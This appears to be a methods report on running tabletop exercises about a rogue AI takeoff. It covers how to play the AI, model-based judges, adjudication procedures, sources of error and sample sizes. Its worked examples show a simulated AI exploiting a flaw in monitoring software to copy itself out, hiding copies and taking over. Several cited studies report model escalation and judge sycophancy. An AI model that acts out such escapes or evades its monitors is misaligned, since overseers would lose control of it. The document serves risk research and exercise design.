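| Language model | Much faster than a person | Many plans, often similar | Habits from training and from its instructions |

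A scripted exercise like Robot Insurgency doesn't need anyone to play the AI. If the AI has to respond to what people do, the simplest choice is to have one person play it, as in the AI Futures exercise, but the AI's behaviour then depends a lot on that person's temperament. A cautious player may hide the AI for most of the game, while a bold one may attack in round one. Organisers who want to compare two policies should therefore have the same person play the AI in every game. That person will improve with practice, so the organisers should also alternate the policies instead of playing all the games under one of them first.

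A team with a hacker, a diplomat and someone who knows how AI companies work will usually find better plans than one person. If the organisers send the team the scenario a week early, it can also do some of the AI's thinking before the game. The extra people and preparation are worthwhile when the purpose of the game is to find new threats.

For most purposes, the game master is the worst person to play the AI. They know every secret on the human side, including which server is a trap, and they would be ruling on their own plans. This may not matter in a small training exercise, because the organisers want to steer the story anyway. In other games, someone other than the AI's player should rule on its moves.

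### Language models in the player's seat

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) was the first large comparison between models and experts, but it is now dated because it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the study, 107 national security experts in 21 teams advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon. They then learned that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and recommended a response. The models simulated teams facing the same decisions.

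GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. GPT-3.5 was more willing than GPT-4 to fire at Chinese vessels. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. A model that behaves the same way whatever goals it is given couldn't play an AI whose goals are set by a dice roll or a secret card.

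Later models stay in character better. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that can play characters, advise people, invent new events, judge outcomes or run a whole game by itself. It was built by In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, and first described in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024). In early tests, a small model often favoured diplomacy even when this didn't fit its character. In an April 2025 game with the larger GPT-4o, six people chose assistants such as a pacifist, an aggressor or a tactician, which gave noticeably different advice. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested something they hadn't considered. This result is encouraging for an AI player who wants a model as an adviser, though the survey was tiny and didn't test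 whether the suggestions were any good.

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a five-turn game about a crisis over a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia's side by itself against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the model's moves were coherent and hard to counter. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, stopped exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. The attachés disagreed over whether to keep pressing Russia, and some said the speed of the model's replies kept them under pressure.

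Experts on Russia found the model too logical. It never made a nuclear threat, and its operations never suffered from delays, corruption or bad information. These are serious faults in a simulated Russia but might be quite realistic in a rogue AI. Two other faults would matter in either role. The model made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland, and the game master reviewed its moves too lightly to catch them. Each move was also competent on its own, but together they didn't clearly work toward a goal. Wolfe recommends giving the model a definite objective that the game master can see, and making it explain which alternatives it rejected.

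The models in a more recent set of games were much more aggressive. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Occasionally an accident made an action more aggressive than intended, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in or withdrew.

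Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of the games with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, so the exact win rates are unreliable. But a designer who adds a deadline to make a scenario more exciting may also change how the AI behaves.

The Arctic model's instructions included a penalty for escalation, so its restraint compared with the aggressive models in Payne's games doesn't show that newer models are more warlike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises experiments with older models, most of which also occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Other research finds that the set-up matters too. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. *The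 Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a study in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. If a model launches an attack in round two, the organisers should replay the round a few times with different wording before they conclude anything about AI.

### Whether a current model can stand in for a stronger one

Using a language model to play the AI gives that side some real speed. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or roughly 2,400 per turn. Claude Opus 5.5, at 97 tokens per second, would write one turn's reasoning in about half a minute. Organisers can also run 100 copies of a model on the same round and collect their plans, which no human team could match. A future AI may also resemble today's models more than it resembles a person, since its developers will probably train it in similar ways.

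But these advantages are far smaller than the ones the exercise is about. In a half-hour round, a model that thinks eight times as fast as a person does four hours of thinking, while the AI in the running example does five years' worth. A hundred copies of one model will produce many versions of the same few plans. The model also can't supply a plan that only a stronger AI would think of.

Another problem is that developers train models to refuse to help with harmful plans, which playing the AI requires. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, a study of AI judges, reports that during a pilot one model twice declined to rule on a move that touched on biological risk. In the main experiment there were no refusals in 3,421 requests. A model that has to devise an attack would presumably refuse more often than one that only judges it. It might also play but choose a milder plan than it could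 have, which is harder to notice than a refusal. The organisers could then mistake the model's restraint for evidence that their defences work.

A current model therefore can't replace the human player of a much stronger AI, but it is a very useful assistant. The player chooses the AI's goal and has the model propose 20 ways to reach it, then picks one and looks for what the model missed. A model playing alone is better suited to the role of the defenders' AI systems. If the game begins in the present, the model is the kind of system the defenders would have in the first round, so it doesn't have to imitate a stronger one.

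### Rules, judgement and argument

In the 1820s, Prussian officers played a wargame called Kriegsspiel, whose rules used tables and dice to settle what happened when a cannon fired at a line of infantry. This was slow, and by the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement instead.

In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues surveyed 100 works on AI in wargames and sorted the games by how freely players can act and how freely the umpire can rule. In chess, fixed rules limit the moves and determine their results. In the board game Diplomacy, players can promise each other anything, but fixed rules determine the results of their armies' moves. An AI system called Cicero has matched strong human players at Diplomacy. Takeoff exercises usually leave both the moves and the rulings open. Matlin and colleagues found that few people had tried to automate such games, so there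 is much less evidence about how AI performs in them.

Fixed rules apply equally to everyone, and players can check them. But they cover only moves the designer expected, and the AI's player is supposed to come up with others. An expert can rule on any move, but the ruling depends on who the expert is and how tired they are.

In a matrix game, the AI's player says what the AI does and why it should work, the other players give reasons why it shouldn't, and an umpire, a vote or a dice roll decides. The arguments can bring out facts the game master doesn't know. For example, someone who has worked for a power company may point out that it has a second control room. However, persuasive players have an advantage, and everyone arguing against the AI may want it to lose. Players also can't debate a secret move without revealing it.

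To address some of these problems, the wargame designer Tom Mouat has participants privately estimate a move's chance of success after the arguments, then reveal their numbers at the same time. In groups of fewer than about 20, the median becomes the odds, so one extreme estimate has little effect. In a takeoff exercise, only people with no stake in the outcome should estimate.

Epstein tested how much the method of ruling matters by having AI judges rule again on 378 moves from nine games of an exercise about the Hugging Face attack, with the same dice rolls. In the original games, the player's own estimate of the odds set the target on a 20-sided die. The roll then got a bonus or penalty of up to three points, depending on whether the player had listed more reasons for success or for failure. For example, one player claimed a 60% chance, which set the target at 9, and had a bonus of 2,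 so a roll of 10 succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was free to set its own target, it required a 12 and gave no bonus, so the same roll failed.

Giving the judge a starting number seems to matter more for consistency than finding the best judge. When judges started from the rule's number and adjusted it, running the same judge again changed 3% to 6% of outcomes, compared with 14% to 16% when they chose the number freely. Replacing one developer's model with another's added only about three percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

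Epstein did not have human umpires rule on the same moves, and no one knows which rulings were right. The fixed rule was generous to players, raising their average chance of success from the 58.5% they claimed to 74%, because bonuses outweighed penalties. A player who listed three reasons for success and admitted no risks gained 15 percentage points. It is therefore better for someone other than the player to estimate the starting chance.

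### A procedure for disputed moves

Suppose the AI in the running example has made 24 months of progress. Its player says the AI uses a flaw in the company's monitoring software to send a copy of itself to a rented server. The security chief's player objects that her team would have found any such flaw. The game master can settle this in five steps.

1. *State the capability.* The AI's player names the skill the move depends on. Here it is finding and exploiting a software flaw, which the game master thinks would take a skilled person a month. "It's a superintelligence" doesn't count as a capability.
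2. *Check the capability schedule.* At 24 months of progress, the AI finishes month-long projects, so the attempt can go ahead. At 12 months it could handle only week-long projects, and the game master would ask for a more modest plan.
3. *Name the limits.* If waiting takes up a fifth of the project, the AI needs about a week. It also needs access to the monitoring software and a server to send the copy to. If it hasn't rented one, that is a separate move.
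4. *Set the odds.* Three neutral people estimate the AI's chance if its judgement were only as good as the security team's. They write down 10%, 20% and 40%, so the median is 20%. At this stage the AI has an advantage of about 120 Elo points, which raises the chance to 33%.
5. *Roll.* The game master first announces what failure would mean, for example that the security team notices half of all failed attempts. The AI succeeds on a roll of 33 or less out of 100.

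If the AI's player has already used a forecast or an undo token to choose this plan, the game master should skip the Elo adjustment, because it represents the same good judgement. For a secret move, the AI's player and the neutral estimators can go through the steps in another room. They will need a short description of the company's defences, since the security chief's player won't be there to explain them.

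Very different estimates may mean people are imagining different plans. If one person writes 5% and another 80%, a minute of questions about the plan will probably help more than taking the median. But agreement doesn't prove the odds are right. In Epstein's experiment, a panel of four AI judges departed from the fixed rule's outcome about as often when they agreed closely as when they were far apart.

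The procedure takes about five minutes, so the game master should save it for moves that someone disputes or that could decide the game. Writing one sentence to explain each ruling is enough to keep later rulings consistent with it.

### Language models as judges

Models sped up rulings at the Army War College, but staff had the final say. According to War Room, staff gave a model the scenario and both teams' plans. The model looked for places where the plans clashed, suggested an outcome and wrote a timeline of the next six months. In large battles, staff decided who won and the model estimated the losses, for example about 70% of two brigades in a failed landing on Taiwan.

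The staff had not told the model how to compare plans, so it generated three criteria, including how well each team worked with allies. These happened to fit what the college teaches. In a takeoff exercise, a model's unstated criteria could just as easily favour whichever plan sounds better organised.

The model also made things up, and the staff had to correct it. Brennan and colleagues see invention as an advantage in wargames, because an umpire has to describe consequences that no one planned for. But if the model invents a backup generator just as the AI cuts the power, that invention decides whether the move succeeds. The game master should let the model add harmless details, such as a name for the night guard, and personally decide any fact that affects success.

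A more serious weakness is that models tend to agree with the player. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as referees of a horror role-playing game, using 5,376 player statements. The models had to decide whether an action was risky enough to need a dice roll. On average they waived 9% of the required rolls, but they almost never asked for an unnecessary one.

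The models made mistakes about 4% of the time when players simply stated what they were doing, but 17% of the time when players added a plausible but irrelevant argument, such as that a wall would be easy to climb because its bricks had rough edges. GPT-5.4 did worst, at 43%, while Claude Sonnet 5 made mistakes 9% of the time. Newer models were not reliably better than older ones.

This is a particular problem in takeoff games, because the AI's player will often argue in the same way, for example that the guard lets the AI out because it has read every book on persuasion. Chen and colleagues left out persuasion and other social skills because human referees disagree about them too, so no one knows how lenient the models would be when judging those skills. Language models also wrote the test statements, though experienced players checked them.

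AI judges also rarely express uncertainty. Epstein's panel could answer "not sure", but none of its members did so in 1,511 rulings. Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favour their own text or that of related models. Epstein cites earlier work in which AI judges preferred text they had written, while Chen and colleagues found no sign that models were easier on arguments from their own developer's models. Using different models as player and judge is a simple precaution.

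When people are present at the game, a model is most useful for keeping records, writing up consequences and listing objections to a plan, while people set the odds. Running hundreds of automated games would require a model as judge. The organisers should then give it starting odds for common moves and remove the player's arguments from each move before the model processes it. They should also have it rule twice on a sample of moves to measure how often its rulings differ.

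### How bad rulings show

One sign of a wrong ruling is that similar moves get different odds. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of persuading a technician to open a door, and two rounds later a foreign spy has a 30% chance with a similar technician. The AI may well be more persuasive, but by the Elo formula these odds imply that it has an advantage of almost 300 points over the spy. If the rules give it only 120, at least one of the rulings is wrong.

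Another sign is that the game master accepts any plan because the AI is clever. The AI's player then describes moves in less and less detail, since detail no longer helps, and nobody rolls the dice. A good check is to imagine that a large intelligence service with the same access, time and staff had proposed the move. If the game master would refuse the service, they should allow the AI's move only if they can name the capability that lets the AI succeed.

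To find most of these errors, the organisers have to compare individual rulings, because counting how often the AI succeeds won't reveal them. Epstein's panel changed 40 of the original 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only eight, because 24 outcomes became successes and 16 became failures. After the game, the organisers can give a second umpire the notes on the ten most important moves, without the original odds, and ask for new odds. If the second umpire gives the AI's escape a 10% chance and the first gave it 60%, the organisers should find out why before they report that the AI escaped.

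## Testing whether the exercise gives an accurate picture of the risk

Suppose the second umpire agrees with every ruling, and the AI in the running example has taken over in three games out of four. The organisers might report that an AI could escape through a flaw in a company's monitoring software, that ministers would argue for a week before shutting down a data centre, or that a takeover is 75% likely.

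These claims need different evidence. One believable example can support the claim that something could happen, if people who know the systems check it. A claim about how people would respond needs players who behave roughly as the real decision-makers would. A claim about likelihood needs both, plus an AI of the right strength, realistic starting situations and far more than four games.

In *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, Parson (1996) draws similar distinctions for climate policy. He separates three tasks: working out which causes and responses are plausible, predicting how others will react to a decision, and estimating the probabilities of unknown events. For example, predicting the effects of an American carbon tax requires considering how oil-exporting countries would respond.

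His chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?" appeared the same year. According to *Parson* (2007), a blog post that summarises it, he thought games were unsuitable for most experiments because organisers can't easily repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He was more positive about using games to generate new ideas and to combine technical knowledge with politics and economics. But he thought a critical discussion afterwards was essential, so that participants can compare the game's lessons with their own experience and challenge its design.

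### What a game can be evidence for

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006), who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative". Rubel means that a game can point to possibilities and to likely causes and effects, but cannot truly predict what will happen.

In one game of the AI Futures exercise, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's stock of computing power for AI. This made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, even more important, because a month of its production was now a larger share of the world total. That possibility is worth knowing about, and anyone can check the reasoning without trusting the game master's odds, but the game isn't evidence that anyone will launch such strikes.

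Games can also provide good evidence about how people respond, because some of what happens in them is real. Rubel points out that the battles in a command exercise are simulated, but the participants really send messages, misunderstand them and make decisions. In one homeland security game, a state agency learned that it had to make a formal request for federal help in a disaster. Similarly, participants in a takeoff exercise with a simulated AI may really not know who can order a company to shut down its computers.

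The players' reasons are often more useful than a count of their decisions. In a war college course on ancient Greece, four of the five student teams playing Athens attacked Syracuse, although they all knew that the real attack had been a disaster. They explained that Persia was threatening Athens's wheat supply and that there was plenty of wheat near Syracuse. A designer who hears a reason like this can ask whether a real government would share it.

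Claims about likelihood are much harder to justify. Rubel distinguishes games where fixed rules determine the results from games where umpires do. Umpires may know what situation the sponsors want next and work backwards to a result that produces it. He therefore thinks umpired games can reveal flaws in a plan but can't show "who would win". This applies to most takeoff exercises, because umpires decide their results. Fixed rules would help only if they described a takeoff accurately, and there has been no takeoff to compare them with.

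If every game begins with a hostile AI already loose, the results can at best show how often such an AI would win from there. If, for illustration, one takeoff in ten reached that point, a perfectly reliable AI win rate of 75% would mean a 7.5% risk of takeover by this route.

### A defeat that nobody played out

The wargame in which players took months to shut down a rogue AI is a good test of these distinctions. It took place in Washington and used the *AI 2027* scenario. The game ended before the copy still hiding on a few computers tried to take over, so the players could only judge afterwards that it would probably win.

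Rubel reports that wargamers use the term BOGSAT ("Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table") for a discussion that people mistake for a game. He doesn't count an event as a wargame if its only data are what participants said. By this standard, the shutdown in the Washington game was a wargame result, but the defeat was only the outcome of a discussion.

The players may still have been right. One could argue that continuing was pointless because human players couldn't have found the plan a superintelligence would find. But that argument applies whenever a single copy of the AI survives, so the game adds no evidence for it.

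The organisers could have tested the conclusion by playing a few more rounds. In one, the hidden computers could have a thousandth of the chips in the running example, enough for 50 copies of the AI. The AI's player would then have to obtain money and computing power through contested moves while people searched for the copies. In another, the defenders could keep some AI systems. In the original game, the players in Washington had shut down every AI that might have been able to compete with the rogue one. If the rogue AI usually lost when the defenders kept some systems, the lesson would be to prepare trustworthy systems that can stay on during a shutdown.

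If there is no time for more rounds, each player can write down an estimate of the AI's chance of winning, with a reason, before the group discusses it. The organisers should report these estimates as opinions and not include them in the count of takeovers.

### Sources of error and their signs

A wargame's scenario can determine the result before anyone plays. In 2000, the Naval War College's annual Global War Game opened on the brink of war, and the Blue side had to act very quickly to avoid catastrophic losses. A small group of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made quick, aggressive decisions that let Blue strike first and win easily. The official conclusion was that networks that speed up command are very valuable. Rubel, who watched the game, thinks the unrealistic leadership made that conclusion invalid.

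A takeoff exercise can exaggerate the value of the AI's speed in a similar way, for example if the game master plays a president who needs three rounds to decide anything. To check for this, the organisers can ask whether any decision by the players could have changed each main finding. If not, the finding was determined by the scenario's design.

Another problem is that organisers tend to invite people who already have views about AI. In at least 10 of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, most players worked in AI development or governance, and its five conference games were all at Effective Altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reasonably think that expert players make the moves more realistic, but experts who share an assumption are unlikely to challenge it. The same people may also return for several games. Rubel describes a military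 organisation that gave findings more weight the more often they came up across games. Because it kept inviting the same senior experts, one person's opinion could look like several independent findings.

The organisers can ask players for their main expectations before the game. If the players' conclusions afterwards match these expectations and no one can name an event in the game that supports them, the conclusions probably came from what the players already believed.

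Players also take more risks in a game than they would in real life. Rubel says this is because no one will die, there may be no subordinates to object, and players face no consequences after the last move. In games about the Cold War, Blue players often lost groups of landing ships by leaving them in exposed positions. In a takeoff exercise, a burst of attacks in the last round is a warning sign of this behaviour. The organisers can reduce the problem by not announcing which round is the last.

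Hindsight is harder to notice because it affects people after the game, when the outcome seems obvious and they remember the clues that pointed to it. It also affects how people remember famous wargames. Before the Battle of Midway, the Japanese fleet's staff wargamed their plan, and the umpires brought back a carrier that American bombers had sunk in the game. Historians often cite this as proof of overconfidence. Rubel defends the umpires because the sinking came from a very unlikely dice roll. He thinks the more serious mistake was ignoring a question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet.

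That question is famous because the ambush happened. A large game produces many warnings, and few people remember the ones that did not come true. A better test of a game's value is to write down its warnings when it is played and check all of them later.

The Midway story is also an example of sponsors ignoring what they don't want to hear. The Japanese plan depended on surprise, and there was no time to make a new one. Rubel therefore recommends analysts with no stake in the result, who report directly to the head of the sponsoring organisation. For a takeoff exercise, this means neither an AI company nor a group that campaigns against it should be the only judge of a game about the company's safeguards.

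The AI in the exercise may be too weak or too strong. It was probably too weak if the humans won because the AI's player ran out of time or forgot something a real AI would have remembered. It was probably too strong if the human players stopped suggesting defences because they expected all of them to fail. Neither sign is conclusive, since a real AI could make a serious mistake and real defences could be hopeless.

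It can help to run the exercise once with an AI that everyone considers too weak and once with an AI that everyone considers too strong. If the humans lose to the weak AI, the finding doesn't depend on generous assumptions about the AI's abilities. If they beat the strong one, their defences are probably good, at least against the attacks that its player thought of. If they beat the weak AI but lose to the strong one, the result depends on the AI's strength, and the organisers should say so in their report.

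Designers sometimes exaggerate on purpose. Gruetzemacher and colleagues made AI progress in Intelligence Rising faster than they expected in reality, to get players to take rapid progress seriously. The faster pace also kept world politics familiar during the game. They later found that the exaggerated pace had been more accurate than their own estimates. Other exaggerations may not turn out to be accurate, so designers should tell readers about any they make.

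Finally, organisers make mistakes, such as using the wrong table or putting a unit in the wrong place. Rubel warns against excusing these as the "fog of war". If the game master forgets to reduce the number of the AI's copies after a shutdown, the organisers shouldn't decide afterwards that the AI had secretly prepared for the shutdown.

### The removal test

The *removal test* shows how much a result depends on each of the AI's advantages. The organisers replay the exercise without one advantage, keep everything else the same and compare the results. Some military games about future wars similarly have one group play with existing weapons and another with new ones.

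This table shows five versions for the running example, once the AI has made 24 months of progress.

| Version | Setting | What changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Full AI | Speed ratio of 20, 50,000 copies and moderate forecasts | – |
| Without speed | Speed ratio of 1 | One copy needs a year to list a power company's weak points, instead of 88 days |
| With few copies | 50 copies | Effective labour on one project falls from 224 to 7 at *b* = 0.5 |
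| Without better judgement | No forecasts, undo tokens or Elo points | A contested move that starts at 20% stays there, instead of rising to 33% |
| With AI on the human side | The defenders have 500,000 copies, one round behind | The rogue AI's advantage in judgement shrinks |

Removing one of the AI's advantages can also change something else. If the AI has only one copy, the humans could win by deleting it, regardless of how much work the other copies would have done. Keeping 50 copies avoids this. At a speed ratio of 1, the company's chips could run a million copies, so the designer has to leave most of the chips idle to remove the speed advantage without adding copies.

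The capability schedule should also stay the same in every version, even though a slower AI would improve more slowly. If the designer changes both the AI's speed and its abilities, no one can tell which of them affected the outcome.

Before replaying the game, the organisers can check which moves succeeded only because of an advantage, if they kept the dice rolls. Suppose a 120-point Elo advantage raised the AI's chance of escaping from 20% to 33%, and it escaped on a roll of 27. Without the advantage, it would have failed. If everything later in the game followed from that escape, the takeover depended on an assumption about the AI's judgement that no one can measure. But this check can't show what the AI's player would have tried after failing, so the organisers still need to replay the game.

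Removing one advantage at a time can also mislead. Suppose the AI can win either by acting before anyone responds or by using many copies to attack in 500 places at once. It would still win if the organisers removed only its speed or only its extra copies, and they might conclude that neither advantage matters. They should therefore also run a version with both removed. In another game, the AI might need speed, copies and judgement together. Removing any one of them would then prevent the takeover, so it would make no sense to ask which one caused most of it.

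If the AI still takes over with every advantage removed, a group of ordinary people could do the same, so the company or government should fix the weakness whatever it believes about superintelligence. If takeovers happen only when the AI has undo tokens, the result depends on a rule that the earlier calculations showed to be too generous. The organisers should replace the tokens with imperfect forecasts before drawing any conclusions.

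### How many games it takes

The *true rate* is the share of games that would end in a takeover if the organisers could run the same exercise endlessly, with new players each time. If three of four games end in a takeover, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 99%. With 30 takeovers in 40 games, the interval narrows to between 59% and 87%. If none of four games ends in a takeover, the true rate could still be as high as 60%.

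Comparing two versions takes more games. If takeovers happen in 60% of games with the full AI and 30% without its speed advantage, the organisers need about 42 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running all five versions in the table that many times would take 210 games. A much larger effect, such as a drop from 80% to 20%, would take only about a dozen games of each version to detect.

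Results from a few games can look more convincing than they are. Suppose the AI takes over in three of four games with undo tokens and in none of four without them. If the tokens made no difference, all three takeovers would still fall in the same version of the game about one time in seven.

Running more games reduces only the error due to chance. If the rules make the AI twice as persuasive as it should be, a thousand games will give a precise but inaccurate estimate of the risk.

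Organisers also can't increase the sample by adding up takeovers from different exercises. Rubel imagines two naval games in which several ships of the same type are sunk. In one of them, the umpires sank the ships on purpose to see how the staff would report the losses, so the combined losses don't prove that the ships are vulnerable. He recommends combining what each game reveals about a problem without attaching importance to how often something happened.

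A team that can run only eight games should record more than who won. It can note the round in which the humans first suspected the AI, how long they took to agree on a response, and which step of the AI's plan came closest to failing. It can also start several games from the same position in round three, so that luck in the first two rounds doesn't hide the effect of the change being tested. If the humans find the AI two rounds earlier whenever it has few copies, that suggests the number of copies matters, even if the AI still wins.

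### Repeated runs with language models

Language models make it practical to run an exercise hundreds of times. In 210 games as long as Payne's, the models would write about 7.8 million words of reasoning. One copy of Claude Opus 5.5 would need about 30 hours to write that much, and several copies working in parallel could finish in an afternoon. A takeoff exercise with more than two sides would take longer, but still far less time than games with human players.

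Running a game many times can show how unusual a particular result is. Rubel describes a student board game in which a small fleet destroyed a much larger one through a series of lucky rolls, which had about a three in 10,000 chance of happening. One player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" People who play only once can't tell how unusual their game was, but a thousand automated runs would show them.

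Automated runs are also good for finding faults in the rules, such as a way for the AI to gain unlimited copies of itself. Designers can vary one setting widely, for example from 50 copies to 500,000, and look for the point where the winner changes. People can then play the versions near that point, where their decisions are most likely to matter.

Repeated runs of a wargame with models playing the roles measure how those models behave under one set of instructions. If the AI takes over in 600 of 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval is only 57% to 63%. That range doesn't account for the possibility that a real president would act differently from a model playing one. We know that models can be too agreeable or too logical for their roles. To check for this, the organisers can have people play about ten games of one version and compare their decisions with the models' at the same points.

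People also learn by playing, and automated runs can't replace that. According to the foreword to *Forging Wargamers*, a book about wargaming, computer wargames often hid how they reached their results, so players couldn't learn from them, and many senior leaders expect a wargame to be an electronic oracle that quickly tells them whether a plan will work. Reporting a thousand runs as a single percentage would encourage the same mistake. The organisers should read at least a few complete runs, including some with unusual endings, and be able to explain why the AI won or lost.

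### What a report should disclose

The American Prospect (1994) warned that people forget how much simulations depend on the models behind them, and that this is especially worrying when policymakers rely on the results. A report on a takeoff exercise should therefore give readers enough information to dispute the exercise's assumptions.

Smith and colleagues set a good example in their report on Robot Insurgency by listing how many officials and analysts took part in each run. This lets readers see that any difference between the third and fourth runs could be due to the players, since the third had 11 analysts and one current or former official, while the fourth had only officials.

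The entries below are invented, but they show how much detail is useful.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and sponsor | "A government agency paid for the exercise to compare two shutdown plans. Its staff did not edit this report." |
| Capability schedule | "The AI started at 24 months of progress and gained six months per round. We chose this pace before play." |
| Rules for each advantage | "Speed ratio of 20; 50,000 copies with *b* = 0.5; 120 Elo points in contested moves; no undo tokens." |
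| Limits and human-side AI | "The AI had to rent all its computing power. The defenders had no AI systems of their own." |
| Events fixed in advance | "The AI escaped before round one in every game, whatever the company did." |
| Rulings | "The appendix gives the odds, roll and reason for the ten most important moves, and a second umpire's odds." |
| Players | "Nine of the 12 players work on AI safety. The same person played the AI in every game." |
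| Number of runs | "We played eight games and stopped one early. We changed the detection rule after the second." |
| What players decided and what they predicted | "The AI took over in three games. In two others, players thought it would have won later." |
| Results that depend on one assumption | "All three takeovers needed the 120 Elo points. With the same rolls and no points, the AI would not have escaped detection." |
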